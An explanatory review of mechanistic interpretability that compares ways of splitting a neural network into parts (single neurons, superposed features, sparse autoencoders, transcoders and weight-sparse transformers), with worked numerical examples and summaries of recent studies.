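# What to take apart in a neural network: neurons, sparse directions, bilinear layers and distributed sets of weights

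## What it means to take a neural network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write only the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good. The resulting network has no labelled parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: split the network into simpler pieces, form a hypothesis about what each piece does, then check the hypothesis.

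Splitting a network into parts is hard because researchers have to choose what counts as a part before they can describe it. Suppose a language model reliably closes the brackets it opens, and somebody wants to know how. The explanation could name a particular neuron, a pattern spread over thousands of neurons, or some of the weights learned in training. A careful description of a badly chosen part can still leave the bracket-closing unexplained.

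### Layers, neurons and weights

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets called biases, and $a$ is the activation, the list of numbers that the layer produces for this particular input. ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in $a$ is a neuron. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias has the value 5 on the input (3, 1). On the input (1, 4) the sum is −2, and ReLU turns it into 0. Without some nonlinear step of this kind, a stack of layers would collapse into a single matrix.

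An activation of 1,000 neurons is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and we can measure it along any direction in that space, not just along the axes. A direction is a fixed combination of neurons, written as a vector. To find how far an activation extends along a direction of length 1, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results (the inner product). A single neuron is the special case where the direction has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

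Most language models are transformers, which have more structure than a plain stack of layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another.

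Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token position at a time. It expands the stream's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinearity to each neuron, and projects the result back down. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that run in parallel and add up their outputs. Within a head, the query and key matrices determine how strongly the current position draws on each earlier one, while the value and output matrices determine what information moves between them.

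An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have contributed to the stream as it has dimensions, so their contributions have to share those dimensions.

### Why the architecture's own units do not settle it

Of the parts that engineers have already named, the neurons in an MLP layer are better units of analysis than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a network with different coordinates but exactly the same behaviour. Rotating the neurons' activations would change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features more likely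 to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they do.

A network's architectural units are often poor units of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues find problems with each kind. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and experiments that edit or intervene on whole layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit. Some representations may extend over several layers. The architectural units can still be useful. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons correspond to something simple, such as a curve at a certain angle. But such cases are exceptions in language models, and a researcher cannot tell in advance which units will be this easy to interpret.

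### What is represented, and what does the computing

Once we rule out the ready-made units, we can look for better ones in either the activations or the weights. Activations change with every input and contain the network's representation of that input. Weights stay the same across inputs and, together with the nonlinearities, perform the computation.

A tiny layer shows the difference. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

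with no bias. On the input (1, 0) the activation is (2, 0). Somebody who decomposes activations would ask what that vector stands for and whether it is a sum of meaningful directions. Somebody who decomposes weights would split $W$ itself, most naturally into a piece that doubles the first number and a piece that triples the second. On this input the tripling piece contributes nothing, and one could delete it without changing the output. On (0, 1) the doubling piece is the idle one.

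Most work so far has decomposed activations, chiefly with learned dictionaries of directions. Sharkey and colleagues object that this takes apart the inputs and outputs of the network's mechanisms and leaves the mechanisms whole. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add a practical complaint. Some activation methods fit a simpler function to what happens between layers, and since that function has a different mathematical form from the network, it is hard to get from the fitted account back to the actual weights. An engineer who wants to change one behaviour by editing weights does not learn from it which weights to edit. Nor does it give a firm basis for predicting what the network will do on a different kind of data. (Sharkey and Bushnaq are authors of both works, so these objections are not independent of each other.)

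Weights are also hard to take apart. The toy matrix above was easy because it was diagonal, but Bushnaq and colleagues describe a real network's parameters as a single vector in parameter space with no obvious division into parts. It is also impossible to tell from weights alone what they are used for, since the same matrix could separate cats from dogs or healthy tissue from tumours, depending on the inputs. So a weight-based method still has to run data through the network, at least to find which parts the network needs to process a given input.

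### Three features in two dimensions

Decomposing either one is also difficult because a network can hold more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". This report uses that loose definition for lack of a better one. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and chose as their working definition a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they said they were not very attached to it. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition.

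Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and the smallest picture of it that shows much has three features in a plane. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Three perpendicular directions would need three dimensions. Here every pair overlaps, with inner product −0.5. If the features have strengths $f_1, f_2, f_3$ (zero when absent, never negative), the layer stores the sum $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$. To recover feature 1, take the inner product of $h$ with its direction:

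$$w_1 \cdot h = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3$$

The $f_1$ term is the desired signal. The other two terms are interference, which lowers feature 1's readout whenever feature 2 or feature 3 is present. A ReLU after the readout removes some of this interference, and the amount depends on which other features are active.

| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Stored vector | Raw readouts | Readouts after ReLU |
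|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and recovery is exact. When two are active at full strength, both are recovered at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the readout. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

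In the middle two rows, the simple readout misses a weak second feature, but the vector still contains the information needed to recover it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane, so the stored vector alone doesn't determine which colour went in. But if we know that at most two of the three are ever present, each point corresponds to only one colour. A failed readout therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent, which is why Shi and colleagues count overlapping features as superposed only if some decoder can recover them to a stated accuracy.

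Training can produce this arrangement because features are usually sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more coincide on only about 0.7%. Keeping two features on perpendicular axes and dropping the third would cause an error on every input that contains the third, which is 5% of them, so by this rough count sharing causes fewer errors.

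Elhage and colleagues observed the trade-off by training very small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five in a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.

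In the triangle example, the first neuron's value is $f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_3$, so it responds to all three features. Superposition can therefore explain why a neuron responds to unrelated things, but so can a rotation. If two perpendicular features are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

Superposition also affects the weights. In the toy network, the effective connection from feature 1 to the readout of feature 2 is −0.5. A researcher who listed all the connections would correctly record that feature 1 suppresses feature 2, but this connection serves no useful purpose and exists only because the plane has too few dimensions for all the features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and suspect that they are the main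 obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, as opposed to its behaviour on one example. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat it with low confidence. Still, the arithmetic of the triangle makes it hard to dismiss the worry that someone who had found all the right features could misread the connections between them.

### Tests for a proposed part

Since no candidate is right by default, researchers need some way to tell a good set of parts from a bad one. Five tests cover most of what they ask for:

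- The parts together reproduce the network's behaviour.
- Any one input needs only a few of them.
- Each part is simple.
- The parts follow from the network itself, and not only from the data that someone ran through it.
- A second run of the method finds the same parts.

Reproducing the network's behaviour is the easiest requirement to check and, on its own, the least informative. The whole network, taken as one part, reproduces its own behaviour perfectly and uses only one part per input, but that part is not simple. Individual weights are as simple as parts can be, but each input needs an enormous number of them. The requirements for few parts and for simple parts therefore have to be applied together, and even then a decomposition can meet both trivially. Sharkey and colleagues note that a large enough dictionary of directions would end up with one entry per data point, each simple and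 each used alone, and would explain nothing.

A stand-in can also match a network's outputs on every input tested while computing them differently. Shi and colleagues therefore place mechanistic faithfulness above substitution on their scale of claims, and ask that an account predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Bushnaq and colleagues build a version of this requirement into their method, in which removing any combination of the parts that don't matter on a given input should leave the output unchanged. They also require the parts to add up exactly to the original weights. This ties the parts more closely to the network than matching its outputs would, but it doesn't determine a unique set of parts, because a matrix can be split into a sum in many ways.

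A method can easily fail the test about data without anyone noticing. Suppose a network receives temperature and ice-cream sales and processes them separately. Because the two rise and fall together, their activations will too, and a method that looks for patterns in activations may report a "summer" direction that no weight in the network uses. This can happen even when the parts are readable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its result in its title. If trained and random networks get similar scores, a high score is poor evidence that the parts reflect anything learned in training.

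Olah and colleagues trained the same toy network twice from different random seeds and compared the connections between features. The useful connections agreed across the two networks, but the interference weights did not. This suggests that agreement could help separate signal from noise, though the repeatability test in the list compares two runs of a method on one network, not two networks. A method with a built-in bias can also return the same wrong parts every time. Disagreement between runs may mean that the method is unreliable or that the network has several equally good decompositions, and researchers dispute whether there is a single correct one. Single neurons pass the test automatically, because the architecture fixes them before anyone runs a method.

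## Single neurons as the parts

Neurons are a natural first choice because a researcher can read each one's value directly from the network on any input, without training a second model to find them. The neurons in an MLP layer also form a privileged basis.

### What a rotation does to a ReLU layer

If two neurons' sums before the nonlinearity are (3, −1), ReLU keeps the 3 and replaces the −1 with zero, so the layer outputs (3, 0). If we instead rotate the original vector 45 degrees counterclockwise before applying ReLU, it becomes (2.83, 1.41). Both entries are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The two rotations change the output because ReLU is applied between them, whereas in a purely linear layer they would cancel.

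Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis, which rules out the coordinates of the residual stream.

The axes matter in trained networks too. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), researchers applied a random rotation inside an image classifier and then retrained the network. Retraining couldn't undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the layers before the rotation had never been trained.

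The privileged axes come from the choice of activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes networks whose unusual activation functions favour other directions, and their activations clustered around those directions. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) proposes functions that treat all directions alike. Such a function can only rescale the whole vector by an amount that depends on its length. Rotating (3, −1) before applying the function would therefore give the same result as rotating it afterwards, and the layer would have no individual neurons to study.

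It is less clear whether separately trained networks arrive at the same neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that image classifiers trained from different random seeds match better along their neuron axes than along rotated ones. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* uses a pair of untrained networks as its baseline and reports that the neurons of separately trained networks do not line up. Both results can hold because the baselines differ. The neuron axes can agree more than arbitrary axes do while the neurons still vary a lot from one training run to the next.

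### Neurons with several meanings

Early work on image classifiers found a car detector connected to neurons that also seemed to detect dogs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to one. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in image or text models beyond toy size has found polysemantic ones. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons.

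Polysemantic neurons can also be hard to notice. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and looked at which ones activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking out or handing over small objects. Looking at any one collection would have suggested a label for the neuron that was wrong for the others.

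Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, and both found one in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. But each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and the annotators found patterns about as often for random directions (82%) as for neurons. The researchers explain this partly by geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and neighbouring sentences resemble one another, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will have something in common.

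The "neurons" in this experiment, however, were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, where no element-wise nonlinearity distinguishes the axes from other directions, so it is unsurprising that random directions looked just as meaningful. The experiment is strong evidence against labelling a part from its top examples in one dataset, but weaker evidence about the neurons inside MLP layers. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons which promote one particular next token may escape the illusion, because their role stays the same across contexts. It examined neurons only near their maximum activation, so it doesn't show what they do at lower activations.

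Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for anyone who wants to label each neuron once and reuse the label everywhere, but they matter less to someone explaining a single behaviour. For example, a neuron might respond to both plural nouns and chess openings. On text without any chess in it, this neuron works as a plural detector, and a handful like it might account for how a model chooses between "is" and "are". So a few neurons can be enough for a behaviour even if none of them has a single meaning. A behaviour could also depend on thousands of neurons that each have only one meaning.

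### A few hundred neurons for one behaviour

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the best recent evidence that few neurons can suffice. They searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that produce a given behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and $m$ measures the size of that preference.

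To pick the neurons, they scored each one by its contribution to $m$. The score for a neuron with value $v$ is

$$\text{score} = (v_{\text{original}} - v_{\text{changed}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where "changed" refers to the same sentence with the subject's number switched. The first factor is how far the neuron's value moves when "secretaries" becomes "secretary". The second is how strongly a small change in the neuron affects the model's preference.

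In a nonlinear network, the second factor depends on where you measure it. Integrated gradients, a common method, averages it over several points between the two values, for which Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes. Their preferred method, RelP, needs only one. It holds the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron fixed at their values for the given input, which leaves a much simpler function to differentiate.

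RelP also needs a correction, because each neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. If the numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient credits 6 to the first (3 × 2) and 6 to the second (2 × 3), for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so the credits add up to the product.

The researchers then kept the highest-scoring neurons, froze all the others at their average values, and ran the original model on sentences they had not used for scoring. They measured

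$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, the fully frozen one by 1 and the circuit by 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, freezing the circuit and leaving everything else alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should then fall to the level of the fully frozen model.

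About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, out of roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position in Llama 3.1 8B.

Such small circuits were unexpected because earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than the latents of sparse autoencoders, the usual alternative. Arora and colleagues found two reasons. The first was that earlier work had measured MLP layers after the projection back into the residual stream, where the axes have no special status. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was the attribution method. With integrated gradients, circuits built from autoencoder latents were still somewhat smaller than those built from neurons, but switching to RelP removed the difference. Neurons were also competitive in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Another advantage of neurons is that they are the network's own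 parts, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the activations, so a circuit built from its latents may need an extra node for the error.

These results cover one grammatical rule in four sentence templates, and the circuits are harder to read than a count of 200 neurons suggests. Because RelP holds attention patterns fixed, the scores don't explain why the model attends to "secretaries" rather than the nearer noun "cars". There are also far more connections than neurons. When the researchers pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness.

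A second experiment used questions about state capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 neurons with high scores on this question. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand for their particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant, and the answer changed as expected for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

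This shows that some individual neurons have a consistent effect across related questions, but not that they have one meaning in general. The 23 neurons are also under a tenth of the circuit and were chosen because they were easy to describe. Some neurons in the agreement circuits clearly have mixed meanings. One in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values, less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues therefore describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built an automated pipeline to group and describe them.

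### Training a network to have fewer connections

Another option is to train a network whose neurons are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

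A neuron in a sparsely connected network can read from and write to only a few places. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere, so training favours representations that use few neurons.

To check this, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it with every other node frozen at its average value. A node here is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The resulting circuits in sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

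The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the earliest MLP layer is positive on any opening quote. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

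Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates nesting. Two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than finding a small circuit alone, because the researchers predicted a failure on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

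Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

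A readable sparse network also does not directly explain an existing dense one. As a first attempt to connect them, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. They changed a quote-type channel in the sparse model and mapped the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

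Only some of the nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had a single meaning across the full range of training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that were also used for other things. Sparse training therefore makes nodes with a single meaning more common but doesn't guarantee them.

The small circuits may also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, another LessWrong post, reproduces the main results on natural-language tasks such as matching pronouns, but argues from four lines of evidence that the pruning method produces circuits that don't reflect what the full model does. Its author warns against simply looking for the smallest circuit that performs well. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem, noting that freezing a node at its average is a lenient test and that their circuits do not fully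 pass a stricter one, in which an irrelevant node's value should be replaceable by any other value it takes during training.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether individual weights, which are smaller parts than neurons, have single meanings. The study applied an automated pipeline to OpenAI's sparse code model, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have their own explanation, while most weights in the dense models do not. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which almost automatically makes the interpretable share of all weights high, so the figure for nonzero weights is more informative.

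## Sparse directions found in the activations

When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, researchers may just be measuring along the wrong axis. In the triangle of three features in a plane, each feature has its own direction, even though the first neuron mixes all three. Nobody knows these directions in advance for a real network, so researchers train a second, much simpler network to search for them.

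### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. To train one, researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activations at one place, such as the residual stream at a middle layer. For each recorded activation $x$, the encoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

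Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent. The encoder takes the inner product of $x$ with that latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias and applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$, in the simplest case a ReLU. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, a column of the decoder matrix. So every latent comes with two vectors. Its encoder row determines when it is active, and its decoder direction is what it contributes to the sum.

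Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction penalises errors, and the other term penalises the use of many latents. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Researchers usually fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent and doubling the length of its direction.

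This penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, which harms the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ways to avoid this. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch instead, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero.

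In the triangle example, suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, so the activation is $w_1 + w_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$. A dictionary that contains the three true directions can represent this as a sum of two latents, each at 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. But $w_1 + w_2$ also has length 1, so a dictionary with an extra direction for "features 1 and 2 together" can represent the same activation with a single latent at 1, for a penalty of only $\lambda$.

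We can add such a direction for each of the three pairs, which gives six directions 60 degrees apart. If each latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\, d_i \cdot x - 1)$, the latent whose direction matches the input equals 1 and the other five equal 0. This autoencoder perfectly reconstructs every input that has one or two features at full strength, using one latent each time, so it does very well on the training objective. But it has six latents for three features, and no single latent is active on every input that contains feature 1.

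### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but not how the network got from one state to the next. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP layer and tries to predict that layer's output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

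Each latent now adds a particular direction to the residual stream when a particular pattern enters the layer. This makes circuits easier to trace because, leaving aside attention and normalisation, the strength of the connection between two latents is the same for every input. A latent with output direction $d_i$ contributes $e_j \cdot d_i$ per unit of activation to a later latent with encoder row $e_j$. With ordinary autoencoders on either side of an MLP, the connection runs through the neurons' nonlinearity, so its strength varies with the input. Latents can also serve as readable inputs and outputs for other kinds of layer, such as bilinear ones.

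A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent write to its own layer and to all the later ones. The predicted output of MLP layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = b^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to \ell)} f^{(k)}$$

where $f^{(k)}$ contains the latents that read from the stream at layer $k$. Suppose three successive layers all strengthen a direction for "this text is in French". Separate transcoders would need a latent in each layer, and a circuit diagram would show a chain of three. The cross-layer version can do it with one latent that has three output directions. The price is a large number of decoder matrices: a 12-layer model needs 78 of them, compared with 12 for separate transcoders.

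The shorter circuit may also leave out real steps. If the second layer strengthens the French direction because it detects what the first layer wrote, the cross-layer transcoder can still attribute both contributions directly to the first layer's latent. It would then predict every output correctly but misdescribe how the second layer produced its output. Both kinds of transcoder leave the attention layers as they are.

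### When one latent becomes several

A researcher who trains an autoencoder has to choose how many latents it gets, and this choice affects which latents it learns. A single latent in a small autoencoder can be replaced by several more specific ones in a larger autoencoder, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues recount an example from earlier work involving base64, a code that writes binary data as ordinary letters and digits. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one trained on the same activations had one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text.

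A simple calculation shows why a larger dictionary would do this. Suppose base64 letters produce the activation (1, 0.3) and base64 digits produce (1, −0.3). A single latent along (1, 0) captures what they share and leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each. Two narrower latents can fit both exactly, and only one is active at a time because a character is either a letter or a digit. The reconstruction therefore improves with almost no loss of sparsity.

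Splitting is harmless if dictionary size is just a choice of how much detail to look at, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that the latents are the network's own parts, because the procedure doesn't determine which size is right. Leask and colleagues made that hope testable by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Some researchers had conjectured that a sufficiently large dictionary would contain such a set.

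### Stitching a larger dictionary into a smaller one

To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. An autoencoder's output is a sum over latents, so one can add the contribution of a latent from a larger dictionary to the output of a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked; if it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the combined output counts it twice.

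The researchers couldn't try every combination of latents, so they sorted latents by direction. They counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (cosine similarity is the inner product after rescaling both directions to length 1). By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel relative to the smallest. Adding them to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%.

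One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest direction in the smaller dictionary has a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger one. So the smaller dictionary had largely missed "make sure", rather than describing it in broader terms.

The remaining latents resembled existing ones, so the researchers swapped them in by group instead of adding them. They linked every pair of latents across the two dictionaries whose similarity was above the threshold. In each connected group, they then replaced the latents from the smaller dictionary with those from the larger. They alternated additions and swaps to move from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages, and the reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

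A bigger dictionary therefore contains both new information and finer divisions of the old. It is less clear whether any dictionary would be complete, however large. The error was still falling at the last doubling, from 1.21 to 1.14, and stitching cannot show that a dictionary is complete because it only detects information missing from the smaller of two dictionaries. The count of novel latents also depends on a threshold that the researchers picked by looking at the data, and they had to lower it to 0.4 when they repeated the stitching on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

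Evidence is mixed on whether sparse dictionaries are unique. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, under a generous rule that let many latents in one dictionary match the same latent in the other. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 30% of latents recurred when researchers retrained from a different random seed.

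### Taking the latents themselves apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to several latents in a smaller one, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate the cause with three colours and three shapes. In a dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, two latents are active for a blue square. In a dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active. When the dictionary is large enough, the sparsity penalty therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", just as it favoured the extra directions in the hexagon.

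If large dictionaries are full of such combinations, it should be possible to break the combinations down. The researchers trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent autoencoder. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them, on average, to rebuild each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that such examples were typical, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

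The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an autoencoder, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So a large autoencoder's latents are approximately combinations of a smaller autoencoder's latents.

This decomposition is only a fair approximation, because the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein direction may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment is convincing evidence that latents have internal structure, but weaker evidence that "scientist" and "German" are the true parts, because the meta-SAE was trained to find sparse descriptions, just as the original dictionary was. Even a perfect decomposition would not show whether later layers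 respond to the parts of the Einstein direction or to the direction as a whole.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their experiments cover two language models and don't include very large dictionaries.

### Features that need more than one dimension

All these methods assume that a feature is a single direction that can be stronger or weaker. Days of the week seem not to fit this assumption. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that when GPT-2's activations for weekday names are reconstructed from only a certain cluster of latents, the seven days lie on a circle in the right order.

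If Monday is at the point (1, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so a single direction along the first axis can't distinguish them. Both coordinates are needed to tell all seven days apart in a way that preserves their order. Moving one day later is then a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which also takes Sunday back to Monday.

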